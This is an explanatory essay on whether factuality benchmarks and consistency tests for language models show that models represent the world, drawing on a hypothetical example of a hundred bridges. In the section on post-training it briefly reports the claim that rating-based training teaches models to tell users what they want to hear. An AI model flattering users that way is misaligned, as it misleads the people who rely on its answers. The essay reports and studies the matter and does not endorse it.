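# Whether factuality benchmarks can show that language models represent the world rather than statements

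## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A factuality benchmark measures how many of a language model's statements are true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false, so developers and researchers publish benchmark scores to show how often a model is right. Every benchmark checks the model's statements against a reference, which may be an answer key, a document, a set of retrieved web pages or the recorded state of a simulated world. Usually the reference is itself a collection of statements that people wrote.

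A high score therefore shows at least that one set of statements agrees with another. It leaves open whether the model represents the world, meaning that something inside it stands for the things the statements are about. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the answer and about what evidence could settle it.

### How a language model learns to produce statements

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, P(next token | all the tokens before it). A token is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came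 next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". After training on trillions of words, the model continues text plausibly but does not yet follow instructions reliably. To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

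The second stage, post-training, turns a model that continues text into one people can use. Developers train it on sample conversations and then on human ratings. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. A second model, trained to predict the ratings, usually does part of the rating. Millière and Buckner describe the aim as favouring helpful, honest and harmless answers. Herrmann and Levinstein say more bluntly that models get better at telling users what they want to hear. Presumably both happen, because raters can reward the truth when they know the answer but otherwise can only reward what sounds right.

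Neither stage, in this basic form, compares the model's output with what the output is about. Pre-training compares it with text, and the ratings compare it with people's opinions. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from this that the model only predicts words and so cannot represent anything else, because that mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth about some things as a by-product. These arguments remove one reason to deny that models represent the world, but to show that they do, researchers have to study the trained model itself.

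### Activations, probes and interventions

While a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with the input. Researchers can read and alter all of the activations.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. The probe receives only these numbers, not the sentence, so Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. Millière and Buckner work through a simple example from grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a model has to treat the subject as plural even though the noun just before the verb is singular. Researchers train a probe on the activations from many sentences whose subjects they know to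 be singular or plural, then test it on new sentences. If it does well, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

The model might still not use that information. To test this, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If erasing the information about grammatical number makes the model write "is" where it had written "are", and other information stays intact, the model was relying on the information about number.

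Interventions can also trace where recalled information comes from. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, refine a method called causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". On the first run, they record every activation and the model's answer, "Paris". On the second, they replace the tokens that name the tower with meaningless placeholders, which alters the probability of "Paris". On the third, they keep the placeholders but restore a few of the recorded activations. The further the probability returns towards its original value, the more those activations contributed to the answer.

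### Statements, facts and truth

A statement is a sentence that a person or a model uses to claim that something is so. One example is "Bridge 17 is open", which can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. The logician Alfred Tarski took sentences to be the things that are true or false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) adds the assumption that these sentences have a fixed meaning and the same content on every occasion. Ordinary statements about bridges meet that condition only once someone supplies a date.

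A fact is a way things are, such as bridge 17 being open on Monday. One entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fact as a state of affairs that obtains, such as an object having a property. It also reports disputes over whether "obtains" means anything more than "exists", but these disputes matter little for benchmarks.

As for truth, Aristotle's formula is that "to say of what is that it is" is true, and likewise to say of what is not that it is not. Tarski turned a similar thought into a condition that any theory of truth has to meet. For each sentence of a language, the theory must imply an instance of this pattern:

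"Bridge 17 is open" is true if and only if bridge 17 is open.

The left side mentions a sentence, and the right side uses it to talk about a bridge. Philosophers can accept this pattern while disagreeing about what truth consists in. On a correspondence theory, a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact, while on a coherence theory it is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Some philosophers hold that there is nothing to say about truth beyond the pattern.

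The coherence theory does not seem to settle the question about benchmarks in advance. Coherence theorists generally require more than consistency, so a model's statements could all fit together without being true. The system of beliefs they have in mind would surely also include those of the person who walks up to the bridge and looks.

### Two meanings of "grounded"

Benchmark builders call an answer grounded if a supplied document supports it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a document and a request, and counts the response as accurate only if the supplied material supports every claim that needs support. The model must ignore outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. A later version, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the same instruction.

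A grounded answer in this sense can be false. Monea and colleagues built a dataset of such cases, Fakepedia, from invented paragraphs, one of which implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Given that paragraph, "Rome" is the grounded answer and "Paris" the factual one. They asked models, all from 2023 or earlier, to choose between the two kinds of answer without telling them to rely only on the paragraph. Mistral 7B chose the grounded answer 90% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 1% of the time.

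In the other sense, which comes from Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), a word is grounded when something connects it to what it is about. Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could mean something in themselves, rather than only to the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words refer to. Code-breakers do something similar with dead languages, but they already have a first language and experience of the world.

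Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) divide grounding more finely in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, into five notions. Two matter most for factuality: referential grounding, which ties a representation to a thing in the world, and epistemic grounding, which ties words to stored information and is close to the benchmark sense. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that language technology researchers use the word for any linking of text to data or to something other than text, so the confusion is unsurprising.

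Neither sense guarantees truth. The answer "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower is false, even though a document supports it. But it is false about the Eiffel Tower only if it refers to the Eiffel Tower, which depends on grounding in Harnad's sense. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on text has any such connection between words and things. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models avoid the problem without solving it, because they draw on text whose human authors had already connected their words to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that at least some models, particularly those trained on human feedback, can acquire the connection themselves.

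### A hundred bridges

Suppose a region has 100 bridges, 50 open and 50 closed. Written reports cover all of them but list five open bridges as closed and five closed ones as open. A language model learns from the reports and repeats them exactly. It scores 100% on a benchmark whose answer key comes from the same reports. An inspector who visits every bridge finds that the model is right about 45 of the open bridges and 45 of the closed ones, or 90% overall.

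Then 20 of the correctly reported bridges change state, and nobody writes a new report. The model gives the same answers as before. On a second tour, the inspector finds 90 − 20 = 70 of them correct.

| | Score against the key | Score against inspection | Consistency of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100% | 90% | perfect |
| After the change | 100% | 70% | perfect |

The score in the middle column drops because each question is taken to be about the bridge as it is now. If the model had dated its answers to the day of the reports, its score would have stayed at 90%. All its answers would have been true throughout if it had said "open, according to the reports", though a driver would have learned less from them.

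Four claims about this model are easy to confuse. One is that its answers are accurate, meaning that many of them are true. A benchmark can measure accuracy only as well as its answer key allows, and this one cannot be used to detect the ten errors because its key contains them.

Consistency is agreement among the model's own answers. The answers will agree when we ask whether bridge 17 is open, ask whether it is closed, rephrase the question or repeat it ten times. They agree just as well for the ten bridges for which the reports were wrong, and just as well after the change as before it.

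A model's answer depends on the truth if it would be different were the facts different. Suppose bridge 17 is open and was correctly reported as open. If it had been closed when the reporter visited, the report would probably have listed it as closed, and the model would have learned that instead. This dependence is inherited, because it runs through the people who wrote the training text, and it stops when training stops. If the bridge closes tonight, the model's answer will stay the same. Live dependence would require a channel, such as a sensor or a search of fresh reports, through which tonight's closure could still affect the answer. A model can be accurate without either kind of dependence. If every bridge in a region happened to be open, a program that always printed "open" would score 100% against inspection, and it would still print "open" if they all closed.

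The last claim is that the model represents the bridges. Roughly, this means that it has internal states that stand for the bridges, that it uses them as standing for the bridges, and that they can be wrong. Two models could give the same hundred answers, and so get the same benchmark score, when only one of them meets these conditions. The first has stored, for each bridge's name, the word that followed it in the reports. The second keeps a state for each bridge and uses it to work out whether an ambulance can reach the hospital, or which detour is shortest. One could still ask whether the second model's states are about the bridges or about what the reports say of them. Ten of the states were wrong from the start if they are about the bridges, but none were if they are about the reports.

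Some would object that the two models do behave differently, since only one can plan the ambulance's route, so a richer test could tell them apart without anyone looking inside. Inferring beliefs from behaviour is an established practice. Decision theorists reconstruct a person's beliefs from her preferences, and philosophers of language have attributed beliefs based on what people say and do. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such methods work for people but doubt that they carry over to language models, whose behaviour is more limited and whose preferences, if they have any, are hard to establish. They recommend examining the models' activations instead.

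The difference between the four claims matters most when there is no answer key. For example, suppose a river flooded last night under a bridge that no report mentions. A model that represents the river, the height of the bridge and what floods do to low bridges might work out that the bridge is closed. A model that has only stored the wording of reports can still give a fluent answer in the usual style. The hundred questions about reported bridges would not have shown which kind of model it was. Herrmann and Levinstein raise a similar worry about models that conduct job interviews, where the reasons a model gives for recommending a candidate may have little to do with what produced the recommendation. They accept that trust does not always require examining a system's internals, and that reliable estimates of its own uncertainty may sometimes be enough. Someone would still have to check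 whether those estimates are reliable for unreported bridges.

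## What factuality benchmarks compare

The designer of a factuality benchmark has to choose a reference, a way to decide whether an answer matches it, and a rule for answers such as "I don't know". Designers have made different choices, which affect what a score can show about the world.

### Short questions with an answer key

The simplest tests compare a model's answer to a short question with a stored answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. A trainer, a person who writes and checks data for the company, wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer, and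 OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. To keep the test hard, OpenAI also required at least one of four answers from its own models to be wrong.

A language model grades each answer as correct if it contains the stored answer without contradicting it, incorrect if it contradicts the stored answer, and "not attempted" otherwise. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

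The main score, called the F-score, combines two shares. One is c, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The other is c/a, the share it gets right out of those it attempts, where a is the share attempted. The F-score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F = 2c / (1 + a).

A wrong answer raises a without raising c, so it results in a lower score than declining to answer. Guessing still often raises the expected score, a loophole that Wei and colleagues acknowledge. An extra answer helps whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 50% gains from a guess that has a 30% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative that subtracts p points for each wrong answer. With p = 9, answering raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right.

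*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The new version removes near-duplicates and questions on which sources conflicted, and gives many numerical answers an acceptable range. Models have to answer without tools, because with tools they get almost everything right. The score therefore measures what a model has stored, but it also depends on how often the model attempts an answer. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were right about equally often on the questions they attempted (53.8% and 54.1%), but GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%, so their F-scores were 52.3 and 28.3.

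FACTS Parametric, one of the four tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, has 2,104 questions on subjects that interest many users. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted the answers with the help of a search tool, and the FACTS team kept only those that a Wikipedia page supported. The team then discarded every question that any of five openly available models answered correctly without searching. Three people checked each remaining answer on the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the test and is one of the models ranked, but the team found that a mixed panel of graders ranked the models in the same order.

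The main score here is accuracy across all questions, so a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 on this score, 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer more often, and it was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3. A companion test, FACTS Search, lets models use a search engine on 1,884 harder questions, many of which require several steps.

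### Long answers and supplied documents

A longer answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole of it would hide a lot. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each text into what they call atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. ("Statements" would be a better word, since some of them are false.) They then check each one against a chosen source:

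score of a text = statements that the source supports / all statements in the text.

A model's score is its average over many texts. In *FActScore*, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and used the English Wikipedia as the source. The average excludes refusals, which matters because ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests. The paper's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has kept its method. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, also keeps the assumption that the source does not contradict itself.

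Min and colleagues say explicitly that they measure whether a source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. A sample of 30 unsupported statements by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, shows the difference. For seven of them, the checkers had to read the whole Wikipedia page, often because the page left out something it would presumably have mentioned if true. One example is the statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which may well be true. In another case, Wikipedia contradicted itself and was partly wrong.

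*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks answers against web search results instead of a fixed encyclopedia. Its checking method, VERIFY, splits an answer into statements, keeps the checkable ones, and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own. A language model then writes Google queries, refines them over five rounds, and labels each statement supported, unsupported or undecidable. An answer with 16 checkable statements, of which 10 are supported, 2 unsupported and 4 undecidable, would score 10/16, or 62.5%.

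Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use a second formula to find prompts that cause models to make errors. They add half the number of undecidable statements to the number of unsupported ones, then divide by the square root of the number of checkable statements. For the same answer, this gives (2 + 0.5 × 4)/√16 = 1. They selected the 1,000 prompts with the highest values, in three tiers of difficulty, from real conversations between users and chatbots.

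FactBench also ran four checking methods on the same models. On the hardest prompts, GPT-4o scored 57% under FActScore, 67% under SAFE, 76% under VERIFY and 87% under Factcheck-GPT. Part of the spread comes from how finely each method splits a text. Factcheck-GPT also relies on its own language model's stored knowledge when it finds no evidence, whereas VERIFY labels such statements undecidable. A score for "factual precision" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

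In FACTS Grounding, the reference is a document of up to 32,000 tokens that comes with the request. Two judge models decide whether the document supports the response, and the benchmark averages their scores. A response that dodges the request counts as inaccurate even if the document supports everything in it, since a model could otherwise do well by saying almost nothing. On a test set of 320 responses, the judges agreed with human raters 76% and 72% of the time. A judge that approved every response would have agreed with the raters about 79% of the time without catching any unsupported responses. These judges are much less reliable than the graders of short answers.

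### Questions with popular wrong answers

A model that imitates text well will tend to repeat popular mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this with 817 questions. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3, then a leading model, answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even if many astrology columns repeat it.

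TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always answered "No comment" would therefore score 100%, so TruthfulQA also scores whether answers are informative. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

Larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA than smaller ones of the same type. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models imitate their training text better, including its mistakes, but say that some questions may exploit other weaknesses. If they are right about imitation, the benchmark detected a case where models matched their training text more closely and gave fewer true answers. But the true answers in its answer key are also statements, each with a source such as a Wikipedia page.

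The table gives the best score each work reports. The scores cannot be compared with one another because the questions and rules differ.

| Benchmark | Reference | Effect of declining to answer | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer key from web pages | Costs less than a mistake | F-score 55.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, September 2025) |
| FACTS Parametric | Answer key with support in Wikipedia | Costs as much as a mistake | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025) |
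| FACTS Search | Answer key that people checked by searching | Costs as much as a mistake | 83.8% (Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025) |
| FACTS Grounding | Supplied document | Costs as much as a mistake | 74.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, December 2025) |
| FActScore | Wikipedia | Drops out of the average | 71.5% (PerplexityAI, 2023) |
| FactBench, hardest prompts | Google results | Not part of the score | 75.7% (GPT-4o, 2024) |
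| TruthfulQA | Answer key with sources | Counts as truthful | 58% (GPT-3, 2021) |

### The argument that only statements meet statements

A grader computes a score from the model's output and the reference. In all the tests above, the reference is text, whether an answer key, a document or a page of search results. If someone closed a bridge overnight but neither text changed, the score would stay the same. So, the argument goes, the score measures how well one set of statements agrees with another, and the world affects it only through the people who wrote the reference.

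The reference is usually text, with a few exceptions. FACTS Multimodal, which asks questions about images, relies mainly on a list of facts that people wrote, but its judge also checks for contradictions with the image. Some experiments use the recorded state of a simulated world as the reference. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) instead compares a model's answer to a question with its answer to the same question inside a longer query.

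In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training text or the user's input, and lack of factuality as output that conflicts with established knowledge about the world. To measure hallucination, they built a test called PreciseWikiQA. A language model writes 5,000 short questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, and another model grades the tested model's responses. They chose Wikipedia because most models have probably trained on it.

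The FACTS team chose Wikipedia for the same reason. FACTS Parametric also consists of short questions with answers that Wikipedia supports, and a model grades the responses to it too. But the FACTS team presents the score as a measure of factuality, while Bang and colleagues present theirs as a measure of agreement with training text. If the two tests shared a hundred questions, a model would get the same scores on them under either description, so a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone which property they measured.

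The two answer keys were checked differently, however. Human annotators checked the FACTS answers against the wider web and rejected any that reliable sources contradicted. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of their answers and found 97.2% of them correct, but their method does not require anyone to look beyond the Wikipedia page.

### What a carefully checked key adds

A benchmark score can be evidence about the world even though the world plays no direct part in calculating it. Suppose inspectors visit every bridge and record whether it is open or closed. Their list carries information about the bridges because, if bridge 17 had been closed, they would almost certainly have written "closed". A model that agrees with the list on many bridges is therefore probably right about many bridges, regardless of how it works internally.

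The strength of this evidence depends on how good the key is, and for simple questions we can put limits on it. Suppose that each question has one right answer, that the key is wrong on a share e of the questions, and that a model agrees with the key on a share s. Where the model agrees with the key, it is wrong only if the key is wrong. Where it disagrees, it can be right only if the key is wrong. So

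s − e ≤ accuracy ≤ s + e.

For SimpleQA, e seems to be small. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions and examined every mismatch with the key. After setting aside the trainer's and the grader's mistakes, they estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. The best model they tested, o1-preview, answered 42.7% correctly according to the key. Its accuracy was therefore between about 40% and 46%, if we ignore that some of the faulty questions were ambiguous or had two right answers. This is decent evidence of how often the model was right about subjects such as award winners and television stations.

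Revising a benchmark can change a model's score by more than the gap between two models. When Haas and colleagues removed questions with conflicting sources and accepted a wider range of numerical answers, the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4. This 4.4-point rise is larger than the 3.3-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on the finished test.

### Errors that the key and the model share

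In the example of the hundred bridges, the model that repeated the reports scored 100% against the key but was right about only 90 bridges. An inspector who got every bridge right would score 90%, because she would disagree with the key wherever it was wrong. The benchmark would therefore rank the model above the inspector. The model's accuracy is at the lower limit above, s − e, and the inspector's is at the upper limit, s + e, because the key's errors raise the model's score and lower hers.

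Answer keys and training text often come from the same sources. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, and FACTS Parametric requires it as a source for every answer. This is reasonable for a test of what a model remembers from training. But if a Wikipedia page gives the wrong birth year for an artist, the answer key and the model may both contain the error, and the model's wrong answer is then marked correct.

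Human checking helps only if the checkers can consult other sources. OpenAI required sources from at least two different websites for each question, and FACTS annotators could consult the whole web, so they presumably caught some errors of this kind. But websites copy from one another, and the third trainer in OpenAI's check also worked from web pages and would have repeated any mistake that all those pages shared. The 3% estimate covers errors that a careful reader of the web could notice. It probably misses others, and it is hard to see how anyone could count those without going beyond the web to archives, instruments or eyewitnesses.

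An answer key can also go out of date. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training ended in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, which agrees with its training text but is false because the Paris Games had already taken place. "Tokyo" would still match a key from 2023. Most benchmark builders avoid this problem by leaving out questions whose answers change. For FACTS Search, annotators judged whether each answer was likely to change in the next five years. This keeps the keys accurate but leaves few questions for which a live connection to the world would make any difference.

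### Leaked questions

Once a benchmark is published, its questions and answers may end up in the training text of later models. Bang and colleagues conclude that this has happened to TruthfulQA, and that some of its stored answers are wrong. TruthfulQA was meant to catch models that repeat what people commonly write, but a model can now do well on it by repeating the answer key, which people also wrote.

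It is less clear how much leaks inflate scores. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) hid one wrong option in each of 513 questions from MMLU and asked six models to fill it in. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and not strictly a factuality benchmark. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time. This would be hard to do without having seen the question, though a model could guess some options from the ones still visible.

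In another experiment, Reddy and Karmakar replaced the names in 100 questions with indirect descriptions. Average accuracy across the models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. They take this as a sign that the models had relied on familiar wording. I would treat that figure cautiously.

GPT-4o did not do worse. An indirect description may simply make a question harder. The breakdown by subject implies an average drop of 11.5 points, but the breakdown by model gives 7.

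### Disputes over words

A model's answer can also contradict the answer key even when both are consistent with the facts. Suppose a bridge is open to pedestrians but not to cars. The key lists it as open, and a model answers that it is closed. The two answers use the word "open" differently, but the grader records a factual error.

Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, tried to measure how often language models' disagreements with a database are metalinguistic, or about the meaning of words. They took 250 entries from Wikidata, a database that stores each claim as a subject, a relation and an object. They gave nine models each entry with the summary of a matching Wikipedia article and asked whether the entry was true. On average, the models rejected 25% of the entries. GPT-4o then classified the rejections based on the reasons given for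 them, and labeled 219 of the 554 (40%) as disputes about the meaning of words.

In one case, a model rejected an entry stating that chocolate is made from sugar, because makers add sugar to sweet chocolate but it is not a primary ingredient. This explanation is consistent with the database about what goes into chocolate, but it uses "made from" more narrowly. The same model rejected the entry that Mary II followed James II as monarch, because she replaced him after his removal. That looks more like confusion than a considered view about the word "followed". Allen and Groth accept that their method may not separate ordinary errors from disputes over words, and no person checked GPT-4o's classifications, so the 40% is only a rough indication.

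Word choice affected scores on FactBench too. The largest Llama 3.1 model had a smaller share of unsupported statements than the other models, but the largest share of undecidable ones. This was mainly because it used more subjective words, such as "solid" and "well-known". On the hardest prompts it scored 68.6%, while a much smaller Llama model scored 70.1%. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the larger model knew less.

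### Three systems with the same score

Even a perfect, up-to-date answer key doesn't show how a system arrived at its answers. Suppose three systems take a benchmark covering 40 of the region's 100 bridges, and inspectors have just visited all 40 to compile the key.

All three systems score 40 out of 40. The first is a lookup table of the published questions and answers. The second collects the written reports on each bridge and repeats the answer found in most of them, which happens to be right for these 40 bridges. The third sends a drone to each bridge and reports what its camera picks up.

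Now the testers add four sets of 20 questions and send inspectors out again to compile the answer key. The lookup table contains only the exact wording of the original questions.

| Added questions | Lookup table | Majority report | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bridges, reworded questions | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| New bridges, most reports right | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| New bridges, most reports wrong | 0 | 0 | 20 |
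| Original bridges that changed state last night, original wording | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first two sets identify the lookup table, but they cannot distinguish the system that repeats reports from the one that inspects bridges. Only the last two sets can, because inspectors checked the bridges again to produce the answer key. If the key had been compiled from the existing reports, the system that repeats the majority report would score 20 out of 20 on each of the last two sets, and the system that inspects bridges would score 0.

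Existing benchmarks contain few questions like those in the last two sets. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric exclude questions whose answers change over time. Haas and colleagues removed questions on which sources conflicted, and FACTS annotators rejected disputed answers. These exclusions make the answer keys more trustworthy, so a high score is better evidence of accuracy. They also remove the questions that a system repeating the majority report would be most likely to get wrong.

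TruthfulQA comes closest to the third set because it asks questions that many people answer wrongly. But reliable public sources usually support its true answers, so a system could do well on it by repeating the most reputable source rather than the most common claim, without inspecting anything.

Full marks on all four sets would be good evidence that the third system's answers depend on whether each bridge is open or closed. They would not show that the system represents the bridges in the sense that matters here, because a switch on each barrier, wired to a printer that prints "open" or "closed", would also get full marks.

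## What consistency among a model's statements can and cannot show

Some researchers test models without an answer key by comparing a model's answers with each other. This lets them use questions whose answers nobody has looked up. But consistent answers can still be false, so drawing any conclusion about the world from consistency requires further argument.

### Kinds of consistency

The simplest test is to ask a model about a claim and its negation. If it answers "yes" to both "Is bridge 17 open?" and "Is bridge 17 closed?", it contradicts itself, provided both questions concern the same moment. Another test is to reword a question and check whether the answer stays the same.

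Other tests check whether a model accepts what follows from statements it has accepted. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of linked statements such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model scores 1 on an item if it accepts all three statements and 0 if it accepts the first two but rejects the third. Items on which it rejects either of the first two do not count. Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate and most coherent model they tested, but they found no clear trend among the others. A program that always answered "yes" would get a perfect coherence score, so the score means little without the accuracy score.

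A set of statements can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) gives the example of three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two could be true together, but all three could not. A model can therefore pass every pairwise test and still contradict itself. Checking a large set of statements together is much harder than checking pairs, and no known method does it quickly in every case.

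Consistency tests can use probabilities too. To do this, researchers need a number for how strongly a model accepts a claim p. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, which gives as(p), and all the ways of saying no, which gives ds(p). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then

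cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model gives probability 0.6 to affirmative replies, 0.2 to negative ones and 0.2 to evasions, its credence in the claim is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Probability theory requires the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1. This definition of credence doesn't guarantee that they do, so we can test whether they do.

Li, He and Li (2026) ran a test of this kind on 160 short texts in *Beyond Calibration*. Each text had exactly one correct label out of three, for example "follows from", "contradicts" or "neither" for the relation between two sentences. They asked two models for the probability that each label applied and, separately, for the probability that it did not. The models were Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model.

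The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Qwen's differed by 0.293 when Li and colleagues took the probabilities from the first token of its answer, and by 0.122 when they asked it to write them out. Jev did worse with all three labels, for which its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. Other models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed the negation test almost perfectly.

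A program could pass all these tests without reading the texts by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every negated label 2/3. Its probabilities would be perfectly coherent but would contain no information about any of the 160 items.

### Agreement across repeated samples

The best-known consistency tests ask a model the same question several times. Language models pick each token partly at random, so their answers can vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, assume that a model will repeat what it has learned, but that its inventions will differ from one answer to the next. For example, a model gives most of the probability to "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a", but spreads it over many professions after "John Smith is a", so its answers about John Smith will differ.

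In the most successful version of SelfCheckGPT, the model first writes a passage. It then answers the same prompt another 20 times, with more randomness. A language model compares each sentence of the original passage with each of the 20 samples and judges whether the sample supports the sentence. Support counts as 0, lack of support as 1, and an unclear verdict as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

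S(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20.

If 15 samples support a sentence and 5 do not, its score is 5/20 = 0.25. A higher score suggests that the model made the sentence up.

Manakul and colleagues tried this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 at picking out the faulty sentences, on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 100 and a random one would get 73. It scored 67.1 on the harder task of picking out the accurate sentences, where a random ranking would get 27. When the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the second score rose only to 73.1. For these passages, GPT-3's own samples were nearly as useful as a short reference text.

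*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a related measure, semantic entropy, which *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed further. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. Semantic entropy measures this spread over meanings rather than exact wordings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Counting them as different answers would make the model look less certain than it is.

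The calculation has three steps. The model answers the question several times (ten, in the main experiments). A second language model then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, the researchers add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), rescale these so that they sum to 1, and compute

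SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

When the model's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can stand in for P(c). Suppose we ask ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers give 1932 in various wordings, three give 1934 and one gives 1951. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

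Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is rated more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" presents a method for detecting confabulations, which it defines as wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, might name the right variant on one attempt and a similar but wrong one on the next. The method does not help when a model has learned an error from its training text and repeats it every time.

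### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The largest model had 72 billion weights, and it is unclear whether the trend continues in today's much stronger models.

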